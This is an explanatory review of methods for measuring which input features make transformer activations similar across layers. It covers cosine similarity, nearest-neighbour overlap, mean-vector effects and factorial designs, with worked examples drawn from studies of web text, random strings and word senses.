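# Which input features make transformer activations similar, and how this changes from early to late layers

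## Activations, measures of similarity and inputs that share one feature

A transformer is the kind of neural network behind nearly all current language models. As it processes a text, each layer computes a long list of numbers for every piece of the text. This list is called an activation (many papers say "hidden state"). Two different texts can produce very similar activations because they contain the same word, have the same grammatical structure, mean the same thing, or merely end in the same punctuation mark. An input feature is a driver of similarity if its presence in two texts makes their activations more alike. To find out which drivers matter, and at which layers, researchers build sets of texts that share one feature and differ in the rest.

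Knowing which input features make activations similar affects how people interpret models. Suppose one unit in a model responds to sentences about lenders and sentences about riversides. An analyst may conclude that the unit represents two unrelated concepts. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (Ait Hou and Hwa, 2026) offers a simpler possible explanation, which is that both sets of sentences contain the word "bank".

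### From a sentence to a next-token prediction

A program called a tokenizer cuts text such as "The heron stood on the bank" into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Pythia and OLMo, two families of openly published models, share a vocabulary of 50,688 tokens. About 28,000 of these are full words or beginnings of words (Papadimitriou and Prince, 2025, *Vocabulary Embeddings Organize Linguistic Structure Early in Language Model Training*). The model starts by looking up each token's vector in the embedding matrix, a learned table with one row for each token in the vocabulary. Before the first layer, "bank" therefore has the same vector in every sentence, except that some models add a marker of its position.

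Each layer then does two things to these vectors. First, attention moves information between tokens. An attention head (a layer has several) computes a weight for each token within reach, with the weights summing to 1, and a value vector for each of those tokens. It adds the weighted sum to the vector at the current position. Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026), in *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, write the addition at position *j* as

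$$\mathbf{z}_j=\sum_{i=1}^{j} p_j(\mathbf{x}_i)\,v(\mathbf{x}_i)$$

where *p* is the weight and *v* the value vector. Second, a feed-forward network, the MLP, works on each token separately. It expands the vector into a longer list of numbers (the MLP neurons), passes each number through a nonlinear function, shrinks the list back to the original width and adds the result to the vector. The smallest GPT-2 model has 12 layers, vectors 768 numbers wide and 3,072 MLP neurons per layer.

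In GPT-type models, each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so the vector for "bank" can reflect the earlier word "heron", but not the reverse. BERT attends in both directions. After the last layer, a GPT-type model compares the final token's vector with an output vector for each vocabulary entry, then converts the scores into probabilities for the next token, which might be "of" or a full stop.

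Each layer adds to the vector rather than replacing it, so word identity that a researcher detects at layer 10 may have been there since the embedding.

### Where to read an activation

Most studies measure the block output, the running vector at the end of a layer. Wolfram and Schein (2025), in *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures*, measure it at the last token of each text. Ait Hou and Hwa instead measure the MLP neurons at the last token of the word they are studying. This choice can change how similarity appears to vary with depth. Block outputs accumulate, so whatever layer 2 adds is still in the sum at layer 9 unless something has cancelled it. Adjacent layers therefore resemble each other almost by construction. MLP neurons, by contrast, take new values at every layer. An input feature's effect on similarity could therefore fade slowly in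 the block outputs and quickly in the neurons of the same model without the two results conflicting.

The vector at a single word can represent that word, but a sentence has many vectors, which a researcher must reduce to one. The last token is a natural choice in a GPT-type model because only its vector can reflect the entire text, but the model also uses that vector to predict the next token, and the token is often a full stop. In *A quantitative analysis of semantic information in deep representations*, Acevedo, Mascaretti and colleagues (2025) dropped the last two tokens of every sentence because they were consistently punctuation and made unrelated sentences look alike. They then compared English sentences with their Italian translations in DeepSeek-V3, a model with 671 billion parameters. Translations matched best when the researchers averaged the vectors of several tokens, less well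 when they joined those vectors end to end, and worst when they used the last token alone.

Averaging token activations discards word order, which joining them preserves. Acevedo, Laio and Baroni (2026) found in *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs* that averaging lowered the measured similarity of sentences with the same grammar and raised that of paraphrases. Joining requires the same number of tokens from every sentence, so they used the last six for grammar and the last three for meaning.

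### Three measures

Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two activation vectors,

$$\cos(\mathbf{x},\mathbf{y})=\frac{\mathbf{x}\cdot\mathbf{y}}{|\mathbf{x}|\,|\mathbf{y}|}$$

Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. It doesn't depend on their lengths.

Nearest-neighbour overlap measures how closely two layers, or two models, agree on which inputs are most similar. Wolfram and Schein take 2,048 web texts and, for each text, list the ten others with the closest activations at some layer. They then make the same lists from another layer or another model. The overlap, which they call mutual k-NN (here with *k* = 10), is the average share of the ten texts that appear in both lists. It runs from 0 to 1. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation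 Hypothesis*, prove that unrelated activations of *n* inputs overlap by *k*/(*n* − 1) on average. With ten neighbours among 2,048 texts, that is about 0.005, so a score of 0.2 is about forty times chance. The score also rises to 1 automatically as *k* approaches the size of the whole set, as *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) notes. Scores are therefore comparable only when *k* and *n* match.

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) takes a table of all pairwise similarities among a set of inputs and correlates its entries with those of a second table, which can come from another layer or from a hypothesis. Papadimitriou and Prince build a hypothesis table for part of speech by giving two words distance 0 if they belong to the same class and 1 if they do not. They warn against reading the correlation as an absolute strength, since a value near 1 would require the embeddings to encode only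 that crude relation. They use a table with random word groups as a baseline.

The measures can give conflicting results for the same vectors. For example, six inputs might have activations that lie in a plane, so that an angle describes each one completely.

| Input | A | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early layer | 0° | 4° | 10° | 90° | 94° | 100° |
| Later layer | 0° | 10° | 4° | 90° | 100° | 94° |

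Between the layers B and C have changed places, and so have E and F. At both layers the cosines within each group of three exceed 0.98, and those between the groups lie close to 0. The fifteen pairwise cosines at one layer correlate with those at the other at 0.98, and by RSA the two layers are all but identical. Yet the nearest neighbour of A was B and is now C, that of B was A and is now C, and so on through all six inputs. With *k* = 1, the nearest-neighbour overlap is 0. Both results are correct: the coarse division into two groups dominates the correlation, while the overlap depends entirely on fine order within a group. (A rank correlation, which many RSA studies prefer, gives 0.73 here.)

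### The common mean vector

Cosine similarity can also mislead in transformers because the activations at a given layer usually share a large common component, which raises the cosine of every pair.

Write two activations as **m** + **u** and **m** + **v**, where **m** is the common mean and **u** and **v** are what is particular to each input. Suppose for simplicity that **u** and **v** both have length *r* and lie at right angles to **m**. If θ is the angle between them, then

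$$\cos(\mathbf{m}+\mathbf{u},\,\mathbf{m}+\mathbf{v})=\frac{|\mathbf{m}|^2+r^2\cos\theta}{|\mathbf{m}|^2+r^2}$$

With |**m**| = 3 and *r* = 1, two inputs have a cosine of 0.8 if their particular parts point in opposite directions, 0.9 if those parts are unrelated, and 1 if the inputs are identical. The cosine can therefore range only from 0.8 to 1, instead of from −1 to 1.

This happens in real models such as GPT-2, where two random words have an average cosine of roughly 0.6 in layers 2 to 8, rising to almost 1 in the last layer (Ethayarajh, *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, 2019). *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (2026) reports similar values for UniAR, a model that handles both text and images: 0.75 for two random text activations at the middle layers and 0.65 for a text activation and an image activation. Under the simplification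 above, 0.75 means that three quarters of an activation's squared length belongs to the common mean. Early accounts described the vectors as occupying a narrow cone. Later work on token embeddings, reviewed in *Output Embedding Centering for Stable LLM Pretraining* (2026), attributes the effect mainly to a common shift away from the origin, with the vectors spread almost evenly around their own centre. In some models, a few coordinates with unusually large values, called outlier dimensions, also dominate the cosine (Timkey and van Schijndel, *All Bark and No Bite*, 2021).

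Ethayarajh corrected for the similarity of random pairs by subtracting a baseline, their average cosine at the same layer. Without a baseline, a cosine of 0.95 between two uses of a word is hard to interpret. It suggests the uses are nearly identical if random words score 0, but less similar than random words if those score 0.99. Subtracting the baseline doesn't widen the narrow range of scores, however. In GPT-2's last layer, random pairs already score almost 1, so no pair can score much above zero after the subtraction, even if its two activations are identical. This limit could explain some of the apparent decline of similarity in upper layers.

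Subtracting the mean vector itself before computing any cosine restores the full range, giving −1, 0 and 1 in the example. This has two side effects. First, the average similarity stops being informative. *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden* (2026) shows that if *K* vectors have equal lengths after mean subtraction, their average pairwise cosine is exactly −1/(*K* − 1), whatever the data, so only contrasts between pairs within the set still carry information. Similarly, *IsoScore* (2021) notes that a zero mean forces the average cosine between random pairs towards 0, which makes any cloud of points appear evenly spread. Second, subtracting the mean can also remove the feature under study, depending on which inputs go into the mean. If every sentence in the set contains "bank", the mean includes whatever "bank" contributes, and subtracting it removes that contribution.

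How much mean subtraction matters depends on the analysis. *From Associations to Activations* (2026) uses regression to relate the semantic structure of models' behaviour to tables of hidden-state cosines. Mean subtraction raised its average peak share of variance explained only slightly, from 0.665 to 0.691. Nearest-neighbour lists based on Euclidean distance do not change when every vector shifts by the same amount. Acevedo and colleagues (2026) claim that this holds for their neighbour-based measure, but it holds only partly, because they first scale each activation to unit length, and distances between unit vectors rank pairs exactly as cosines do.

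### Isolating one driver

The simplest design is the matched pair. For example, "The old sailor slept in the cabin" and "A young lawyer spoke at the hearing" have the same sequence of parts of speech but unrelated meanings. If their activations are more similar than those of arbitrary sentences, their shared grammar may be the reason. But the two sentences also have the same number of words and probably end in the same punctuation, and any feature they share could explain the similarity.

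A factorial design separates the effects of two features by testing every combination of them. Ait Hou and Hwa pair sentences whose target words are the same or different and have the same or different meanings, which gives four conditions. Suppose the average cosines at one layer were as follows (the numbers are invented).

| | Same meaning | Different meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Same word | 0.80 | 0.62 |
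| Different word | 0.46 | 0.30 |

The main effect of the word is the difference between the row averages, 0.71 − 0.38 = 0.33. The main effect of meaning is the difference between the column averages, 0.63 − 0.46 = 0.17. At this layer, a shared word raises similarity about twice as much as a shared meaning. Repeating the calculation at every layer gives a curve for each effect, and if the curves cross, the feature with the larger effect has changed.

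The interaction is how much one effect depends on the other. Sharing a meaning adds 0.80 − 0.62 = 0.18 when the word is the same and 0.46 − 0.30 = 0.16 when it differs, so the interaction is 0.02 and the two effects are nearly additive. If the top left cell had been 0.95, sharing a meaning would have added 0.33 in one row and 0.16 in the other. The interaction would have been 0.17, and a single figure for the effect of meaning would have described neither row. Ait Hou and Hwa report interactions smaller than 0.04 in absolute size in all their models and treat the effects as additive. This bound supports that treatment when the cells lie far apart. In the largest model, LLaMA-2-70B, however, the two mixed conditions average 0.117 and 0.076. The bound allows an interaction almost as large as the 0.041 gap between them, so it is weak evidence that the effects are additive in that model.

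Both designs work on similarities. A third approach works on the vectors and tries to remove a feature from them. Average the activations of many sentences that share a grammatical structure but differ in meaning. The meanings should roughly cancel, and the average, or centroid, is then an estimate of what the structure contributes. Projection removal takes an activation **x** and subtracts its component along the centroid **c**:

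$$\mathbf{x}\;\rightarrow\;\mathbf{x}-\frac{\mathbf{x}\cdot\mathbf{c}}{|\mathbf{c}|^2}\,\mathbf{c}$$

If **x** = (3, 1, 0), **y** = (3, 0, 1) and **c** = (1, 0, 0), removing the components of **x** and **y** along **c** lowers their cosine from 0.9 to 0, because the two vectors are similar only along **c**.

Acevedo and colleagues show that subtracting **c** itself, though it looks simpler, can create similarity between vectors that have none. If **c** is (1, 0, 0), the vectors (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1) have no component along **c** and a cosine of 0. Subtracting **c** from each gives (−1, 1, 0) and (−1, 0, 1), whose cosine is 0.5. The researchers also leave the sentences under test and their neighbours out of the centroids, because otherwise the projection would remove parts of the vectors being compared. Any similarity that remains after the projection is removed is hard to interpret, because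 it may have other causes or may come from the same feature in a form that one direction does not capture.

The last method splits the activations among several factors at once. Houghton, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Everyone Was Right*, apply it to words such as "walk" that occur both as nouns and as verbs. They average the activations of word *i* in class *c* over many contexts and write the result as

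$$M[i,c]=\mu+\alpha(i)+\beta(c)+\gamma(i,c)$$

Here μ is the overall mean, α is the word's contribution in either class, β is the class's contribution for every word, and γ is the interaction, the part specific to "walk" as a verb. In one coordinate, for example, "walk" might average 9 as a noun and 5 as a verb, while "run" averages 3 as both. The overall mean is then 5. The word term is +2 for "walk" and −2 for "run", and the class term is +1 for nouns and −1 for verbs. Without an interaction, "walk" as a noun would average 5 + 2 + 1 = 8. It averages 9, so its γ is +1. For each of the four combinations of word and class, the squared terms are 4 for the word, 1 for the class and 1 for the interaction. The word therefore accounts for two thirds of the variation among the four averages, and the class and the interaction account for a sixth each.

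With real data the averages are noisy, and squaring turns noise into apparent signal because a square is never negative. Houghton and colleagues therefore split the occurrences of each word into two halves, estimate every component once from each half, and multiply the two estimates. Noise that differs between the halves then cancels. The resulting shares describe only the differences among the averages and exclude variation from one context to the next.

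### Random pairs and mismatched centroids

Two controls recur in these studies. The first is random pairing, in which researchers keep the same inputs and measure but shuffle which sentences are paired. If similarity persists, the shared feature did not cause it. When Acevedo and colleagues shuffled their matched sentences, similarity fell to about 0 at every layer of DeepSeek-V3.

Gröger and colleagues turn the shuffle into a general procedure. They repeat it many times, take a high percentile of the shuffled scores as the zero point and count only similarity above it. This correction matters most for measures that use all pairwise similarities at once, because their chance scores rise as the number of vector dimensions grows relative to the number of inputs. It also matters when a study reports the best score across many layers, because the maximum of many chance scores is higher than a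 typical one. Each shuffle must then include picking the best layer. The procedure assumes that the inputs are interchangeable. Matched sets often violate this assumption because they contain clusters of sentences built on one template, so the shuffle has to account for these clusters.

The second control is for projection removal. Every centroid contains the common mean vector unless the researcher has subtracted it, and every centroid of English sentences contains whatever English sentences have in common. Removing any centroid may therefore lower similarity a little. The control removes a randomly chosen mismatched centroid, either of a different structure or of an unrelated sentence's meaning. Only the additional drop from removing the correct centroid is evidence about the feature. In Acevedo and colleagues' data, removing the correct centroids lowered similarity more than removing mismatched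 ones, but removing mismatched ones also lowered it.

### Two meanings of "similar"

Papers use "similarity" for two different comparisons. In one, two inputs pass through the same model and the researcher compares their activations at one layer, for example by taking the cosine between two occurrences of "bank". In the other, the same set of inputs passes through two layers, or two models, and the researcher compares the two resulting sets of activations. *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, a survey of similarity measures by Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023), calls the vector for one input an "instance representation" and the matrix of all these vectors a "representation". When Wolfram and Schein call two layers similar, they mean that the same texts are neighbours in both layers.

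The second comparison often builds on the first. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) computes the similarity of every pair of examples within each network, then compares the two tables of similarities. The tables can agree perfectly because both models group texts by topic or because both group them by their last token, so agreement does not show which feature made any two inputs similar.

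Some experiments on matched sentences also compare neighbours. Acevedo and colleagues collect activations at one layer for their original sentences and, separately, for the grammatical partners of those sentences. They compute distances only within each collection. They then use a rank-based measure, related to nearest-neighbour overlap, to check whether originals that are close together have partners that are also close together. A high score means that the two collections have the same arrangement. The score can be high even if no sentence lies near its own partner, whereas the cosine between a sentence and its partner would measure that closeness directly.

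## Nearest neighbours in web text and in random strings

Matched sets and factorial designs can only test features that a researcher has thought of. For example, they won't show that endings matter unless someone builds a set of texts that end in the same phrase. Researchers can instead start from the activations, by finding ordinary texts whose activations are close together at some layer and looking for what those texts have in common.

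Wolfram and Schein tested whether different models arrange texts in the same way. They ran 2,048 texts from OpenWebText, a collection that consists mostly of news articles, through 24 openly available models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. The models came from Google, Meta, Mistral, Microsoft and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi. At every layer, they compared the last token's activation across texts and listed each text's ten nearest neighbours by cosine similarity.

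### An article about ice climbing

One of the texts is from a series on training for ice climbing. At layer 10 of Llama-3.1-8B, its three nearest neighbours are a piece about Democrats' reactions to Donald Trump, a report of charges filed at a Swedish district court, and a quiz on *The Great British Bake Off*. The same three are nearest at layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B, a model from a different company, and seven of the ten nearest neighbours are the same at both layers.

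Wolfram and Schein noticed that many of these texts end with a request to follow someone on Twitter. They suggest that mentions of Twitter might dominate the activations at both layers.

Layer 30 of Llama gives ten entirely different neighbours, six of which are also on the list from layer 40 of Gemma. These two later lists include a 1949 letter to George Orwell, an item about a Manchester City signing and a notice of a museum event in El Paso. Wolfram and Schein found no surface feature that connects these texts, though they say one may exist, and they do not claim to know why any of the layers produced its neighbours. Early and late layers are less clearly separated across all four lists, since an announcement by the company UrtheCast and a page that opens with JavaScript code each appear on at least one earlier and one later list.

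The Twitter observation has several possible explanations. Besides mentioning Twitter, texts that end with such a request may share their last token, their last few words and their likely continuation. They may also come from similar news sites and have the same layout. Wolfram and Schein do not report how many of the 2,048 texts end this way. If 100 did, a random list of ten would contain about 0.5 of them, and six would be far more than chance, but if 1,000 did, a random list would contain about five, and six would be close to chance. Even a large excess would not identify the cause. Deleting the last sentence of the climbing article and recomputing its neighbours would be a more direct test, as would keeping the sentence and replacing only the word "Twitter".

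Nearest neighbours also depend on the size of the sample. *Back into Plato's Cave* points out that in a small collection, unrelated items can be neighbours because nothing closer is available. For text activations from the model OpenLlama, the average cosine similarity between a caption and its nearest neighbour rose from 0.502 to 0.757 when the collection grew from 1,024 captions to a million. Perhaps the climbing article has neighbours with the same sign-off because the sample contains no other article on climbing. With a million texts, the same layer might put climbing articles first. A neighbour list therefore shows which features separate the texts in that sample, and a feature that few of them share is unlikely to appear.

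### Agreement expected by chance

One article could be a lucky choice, so Wolfram and Schein average the overlap over all texts. If *D* is the set of texts and *U*ₖ(*x*, *f*) the set of *k* nearest neighbours of text *x* at layer *f*, the overlap between layers *f* and *g* is

$$M_k(f,g)=\frac{1}{k\,|D|}\sum_{x\in D}\left|U_k(x,f)\cap U_k(x,g)\right|$$

The climbing article contributes 7/10 to the average for layer 10 of Llama and layer 20 of Gemma.

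If the neighbours in both layers were random, the overlap would average 10/2047, or about 0.005. The standard deviation of this average over 2,048 texts would be about 0.0005. A score of 0.02 would therefore be about 30 standard deviations above chance, and the scores Wolfram and Schein observe between models are far higher than chance.

Overlap can easily exceed what this null model predicts, because the model assumes that every set of ten texts is equally likely and that the lists for different texts are independent. In practice, a few texts may lie near the centre of the cloud of activations and appear on many lists. If the same texts are central in two transformers, the overlap rises even where the transformers arrange the remaining texts differently. Wolfram and Schein therefore put more weight on which layers match than on how high the scores are.

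Later work partly supports the measure. When Gröger and colleagues corrected similarity scores against shuffled data, neighbourhood agreement between models of different modalities remained significant, while most of the agreement on global measures disappeared. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, pairs of models of the same modality, such as the 3-billion-parameter and 13-billion-parameter versions of OpenLlama, still had an overlap of 0.35 to 0.62 in collections of up to 15 million items. A small sample can therefore make neighbour lists misleading to read, but it does not by itself explain why two language models produce similar lists.

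### Corresponding layers in different models

For each pair of models, Wolfram and Schein compute the overlap between every layer of one and every layer of the other. Gemma-2-9B has 42 layers and Llama-3.1-8B has 32, so their table has 42 by 32 scores. The high scores form a diagonal band from the models' first layers to their last, which means that layers match best at roughly the same relative depth. The best match is about as good in the middle of the models as at either end. The band remains when *k* is 1 instead of 10.

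The correspondence between layers at similar relative depths is loose in places. Layer 10 of Llama is 31% of the way through its model and layer 20 of Gemma is 48% of the way through, yet they shared seven of the climbing article's neighbours. The early layers of Llama-3.1-70B, which has 80 layers, correspond almost one to one with those of Mistral-7B, which has 32. The middle layers of the larger model correspond to only a few layers of the smaller one, and the late layers all resemble each other.

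The statistical test compares the average score near the diagonal with the average elsewhere. In a table with *n* rows and *m* columns, where *n* is at least *m*, the cell in row *i* and column *j* counts as near the diagonal if *j* ≤ *i* ≤ *j* + *n* − *m*. The average was higher near the diagonal for every pair of models. The largest p-value from an ordinary t-test was 8 × 10⁻⁷, but that test assumes the cells are independent, and neighbouring cells are not, because adjacent layers have similar activations. Wolfram and Schein therefore cut each table into overlapping blocks of 5 by 5 cells and reassembled blocks at random 100,000 times. This preserves the similarity between adjacent cells but destroys any large-scale pattern. The largest p-value over all pairs was then 0.0048, or 0.015 with blocks of 10 by 10.

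How much the test shows depends on how many layers each model has. If the two models have equally many, the diagonal is a single line of cells. For an 80-layer and a 16-layer model, the definition counts 1,040 of the 1,280 cells as near the diagonal. The other 240 are in two corners, where early layers of one model are compared with late layers of the other. A significant result for this pair therefore shows only that early layers differ from late ones. Some pairs also consist of a base model and its instruction-tuned version, which did not learn independently.

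Still, the diagonal implies that the features that make texts similar, or their relative weights, change with depth, and that they change in a similar order in different models. If a single feature, such as topic or length, determined the neighbours at every layer, every layer would match every other.

### Strings of random characters

Wolfram and Schein came closest to identifying what makes activations similar when they replaced the web texts with 2,048 strings of 100 random letters, digits and punctuation marks. Different models still shared neighbours, but the diagonal disappeared. All early and late layers resembled each other across models, while the middle layers did not. Wolfram and Schein inspected the neighbours and found that early and late layers tend to group strings by their last few characters. A string ending in "Uc", for example, generally has any other strings ending in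 "Uc" among its neighbours.

This is better evidence than the Twitter example because two random strings that end in "Uc" are no more alike in their other 98 characters than any other two strings. News articles with the same sign-off may also share a publisher, a layout and a subject.

With the 94 printable characters of an English keyboard, each string would share its last character with about 22 of the other 2,047 strings, but its last two characters with only 0.23 on average. About four strings in five would have no partner with the same last two characters. Most of a string's ten nearest neighbours must therefore typically match it on the last character alone, or on something else. The result fits a strong effect of the last token, with some contribution from the tokens just before it.

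Activations in early and late layers may depend on the string's ending for different reasons. In an early layer, the last token's activation still contains much of that token's own embedding. In a late layer, the activation has to help predict the next token, and the last few characters of a random string may be the most useful for that. Strings with similar endings would then have similar activations because they lead to similar predictions. The experiment cannot separate these causes because it has no strings with different endings and the same likely continuation.

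Wolfram and Schein suggest that the middle layers may depend less on superficial features. But low overlap between models shows only that they group the strings differently. One model's middle layers might group them by number of digits and another's by number of tokens, and both features are superficial.

The results from random strings also limit what we can conclude about late layers from the climbing article. At layer 30 of Llama, near the end of the model, the article's neighbours shared no obvious surface feature, whereas late layers group random strings by their endings. These results are compatible if late layers respond to whatever is relevant to predicting the next token. In a news article, that may be the subject or style of the whole passage.

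Mudarisov, Burtsev and State (2026), in *The Geometry of Inference in Transformer Residual Streams*, used ordinary web text to test how the last token affects the similarity of activations. They chose 50 frequent tokens and collected 40 passages ending in each, all from different documents. They compared each passage's last-token activation at every layer with the final-layer activations of the same passage, the 39 other passages with the same last token, and, as a control, 39 passages with different last tokens. At the first layer of Qwen2.5-1.5B, 36.4% of the final-layer activations from same-token passages were closer to the passage's activation than its own final-layer activation was, compared with 5.8% of those from control passages. In Gemma-7B the figures were 25.3% and 5.9%. Sharing a last token clearly makes activations more alike at this depth.

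Earlier words also affect the first-layer activation. If the last token alone determined it, all 40 passages in a group would have the same first-layer activation. On average across the group, exactly half of the same-token alternatives would then be closer to it than the passage's own final state, barring ties. Both observed figures are well below half. The main limitation is that Mudarisov and colleagues compare early activations with final ones, so their figures do not directly measure how close two passages are to each other at the first layer.

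### Translated books and instruction prompts

IMDB film reviews produced much the same diagonal as the news articles. Wolfram and Schein also gave one model English passages from books and the other model the German translations. Overlap was lower than within one language, but a faint diagonal remained, and agreement was highest between middle layers.

The two models receive different words, so shared vocabulary cannot directly explain the agreement. Shared meaning is a natural explanation, but translation also preserves other features of the text. Long passages usually stay long, names often stay the same, and a line of dialogue still ends with a quotation mark. That quotation mark could matter a good deal when the activation comes from the last token.

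The second change concerned Gemma-2-9B and its instruction-tuned version, which was trained further to follow users' requests. On web text, the two models had similar neighbours at all depths. On IFEval, a set of prompts that test whether a model follows instructions, their neighbours diverged in the later layers. Wolfram and Schein suggest that late layers may perform the functions that instruction tuning changes, or that the developers may have trained only those layers.

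The second explanation does not easily account for the web-text result unless the changes to those layers matter only for instructions. A simpler explanation is that late activations are similar when the next-token predictions are similar. Both versions are likely to continue a news article, but after a request, the base model may extend the request while the tuned model begins an answer. The two versions would then arrange the articles alike and the requests differently. Wolfram and Schein did not compare the predictions, so this remains a conjecture.

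### Features of whole neighbourhoods

Researchers can use statistics instead of reading individual lists of neighbours. In *Linguistic Features of Local Geometry in Language Models*, Domenichelli, Macocco and colleagues (2026) took short English excerpts, cut each off at a full stop, and found each one's 1,000 nearest neighbours among 15,000 others. They estimated each neighbourhood's intrinsic dimension, roughly the number of independent directions in which the neighbours vary. They then trained a random forest, which combines many decision trees, to predict this number from 46 features of the excerpt, including its length, grammar and word frequencies.

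The features explained about a quarter of the variation in dimension at layer 2, 44 to 55% in the middle layers and 26 to 43% near the last layer. The researchers measured each feature's importance by shuffling the features one at a time and recording how far the explained share fell. The table gives the most important feature in each case, with the fall in parentheses.

| Model | Early layer | Middle layer | Late layer |
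|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-6.9B | Number of tokens (0.159) | Share of common nouns (0.149) | Share of common nouns (0.075) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Number of tokens (0.163) | Characters per token (0.136) | Sentences headed by a verb (0.138) |
| Apertus-8B | Number of tokens (0.199) | Share of common nouns (0.137) | Share of proper nouns (0.148) |

The result is clearest in the early layers, where length had the largest effect in all three models and no other feature had an effect above 0.042. However, the activation comes from the last token, so an excerpt's length is also that token's position, and position may be the actual cause.

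Intrinsic dimension describes how varied an excerpt's neighbours are, not what they share, so it is only indirect evidence of what makes activations similar. An excerpt full of common nouns tends to have a low-dimensional neighbourhood in the middle layers, but its neighbours may not be full of common nouns themselves. These neighbourhoods are also much broader than Wolfram and Schein's, since they include one excerpt in 15 instead of one in 205. Domenichelli and colleagues add that the features correlate with topic, genre and meaning, and their controls only partly separate them.

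### Attributing similarity to pairs of tokens

Another way to look for drivers without choosing them in advance is to take one similarity score and divide it among the words of the two texts. Vasileiou and Eberle (2024), in *Explaining Text Similarity in Transformer Models*, did this for sentence vectors from BERT and related models with a method called BiLRP. The similarity of two sentences is the dot product of their vectors, a sum over coordinates *m*. BiLRP traces each coordinate back through the layers and assigns every token *i* a share *r*ₘ(*i*) of it. The contribution of token *i* in one sentence and token *i′* in the other is then

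$$R_{ii'}=\sum_m r_m(i)\,r'_m(i')$$

If the shares of each coordinate add up to its value, the contributions of all token pairs add up to the similarity score. In practice, a small part of the score remains unassigned because bias terms inside the network don't belong to any token.

To check BiLRP, Vasileiou and Eberle trained a BERT model to count the nouns that two sentences share, so they knew which token pairs should matter. BiLRP's contributions had an average cosine of 0.81 with the correct pattern, against 0.67 for a direct comparison of token embeddings. In models without special training for similarity, large contributions often came from identical tokens. When they averaged BERT's token vectors, the largest contribution came from separator markers, followed by pairs of nouns. BERT adds these markers to every input, so they probably raise the similarity of all sentence pairs, much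 as a common mean vector does.

Möller, Nikolaev and Padó (2023), in *An Attribution Method for Siamese Encoders*, had divided similarity scores differently and found that a few token pairs, often involving nouns or verbs, can dominate a score, though accurate scores required most of the tokens. In a review, *Interpretable Text Embeddings and Text Similarity Explanation*, Opitz, Möller and colleagues (2025) warn that no such method is certain to reflect what the model computes, and recommend treating each as a separate piece of evidence. The methods are also slow, since they need two backward passes through the network for every coordinate of the sentence vector. With 768 coordinates, one pair of sentences took Vasileiou and Eberle about two minutes. Their analysis covers whole sentence vectors and does not trace how the contributions change from layer to layer.

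## The same word with different meanings, and different words with the same meaning

Sentences that share a word usually share a topic too. So when a method traces the similarity of two sentences to a shared word, the cause could be the word's spelling or its meaning. To tell which, researchers need pairs of words that share only their spelling, such as "bank" the lender and "bank" the riverside, or only their meaning, such as "mistake" and "error".

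### One word in many contexts

Ethayarajh measured how much context changes a word's vector in BERT, GPT-2 and ELMo, an older model built from recurrent networks. A word's self-similarity is the average cosine between all pairs of its occurrences, calculated for words that occurred in at least five different sentences. With the random-pair baseline subtracted, self-similarity fell towards the upper layers of all three models. It was lowest in GPT-2's last layer, where the baseline is so close to the maximum cosine of 1 that the score could hardly have been higher.

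Words such as "the", "of" and "and" had some of the lowest self-similarities, although they are hardly ambiguous. Ethayarajh concluded that the variety of contexts a word appears in affects its vector more than its number of senses does.

Ethayarajh also tested how well one fixed vector could replace all the contextual vectors of a word. After a correction for random words, the best single direction explained less than 5% of the variance on average at every layer. This is hard to reconcile with the cosine similarities. If vectors of equal length have an average cosine of 0.6, one direction must account for at least 60% of their total squared length. Even random words are that similar in GPT-2's layers 2 to 8, yet the best direction explained only about 30% of the variance before the correction. Perhaps the software first subtracted each word's average vector, as is usual in principal component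 analysis. In that case, the 5% describes how a word's vectors vary around their average, and they could still share a large component.

### Four kinds of sentence pair

Ethayarajh's contexts differ in sense, grammar and neighbouring words at once, so Ait Hou and Hwa use a factorial design to isolate sense. Their sentences come from SemCor, a collection of 1960s prose in which human annotators marked the dictionary sense of each word. They chose 407 ambiguous words (156 nouns and 251 verbs), each with two clearly different senses and 5 to 15 sentences per sense. They ran the sentences through nine models with 110 million to 70 billion parameters and compared the MLP neuron activations at the target word.

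| What the pair shares | Example | Number of pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Word and sense | "bank" (lender), "bank" (lender) | about 40,700 |
| Word only | "bank" (lender), "bank" (riverside) | about 40,700 |
| Sense only | "mistake", "error" | about 12,500 |
| Neither | "bank", "kick" | about 40,700 |

The average cosine fell in the order listed in all nine models. On average, activations for two unrelated senses of the same word were more similar than activations for two synonyms (p < 0.001 after correction for multiple tests). There are fewer synonym pairs because only 251 of the 407 words had a synonym that occurs often enough in SemCor.

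### From four similarities to a share

Ait Hou and Hwa summarize the four averages in a lexical contribution ratio:

$$R=\frac{s_{\text{word}}-s_{\text{sense}}}{s_{\text{both}}-s_{\text{neither}}}$$

Here *s* is the average similarity of the pairs that share what the subscript names. Suppose that a pair with nothing in common has similarity *b*, that a shared word adds *L*, and that a shared sense adds *S*. The four averages are then *b* + *L* + *S*, *b* + *L*, *b* + *S* and *b*, and

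$$R=\frac{(b+L)-(b+S)}{(b+L+S)-b}=\frac{L-S}{L+S},\qquad \frac{L}{L+S}=\frac{1+R}{2}$$

The second equation gives word form's share of the combined effect. If *R* is 1, word form accounts for all of it, and if *R* is 0, word form and sense contribute equally. Even a low positive *R* therefore means that word form contributes more than sense. In GPT-2, *R* falls from 0.74 at the first layer to 0.29 at the last, which means word form's share falls from 87% to about 65%.

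The derivation assumes that the two effects are additive, but both equations hold exactly without that assumption if *L* and *S* stand for the main effects, each averaged over the two rows or columns of the factorial table, because the interaction then cancels. The invented cosines in the earlier example have main effects of 0.33 and 0.17. They give *R* = (0.62 − 0.46)/(0.80 − 0.30) = 0.32 and a word share of 0.33/0.50, or 66%.

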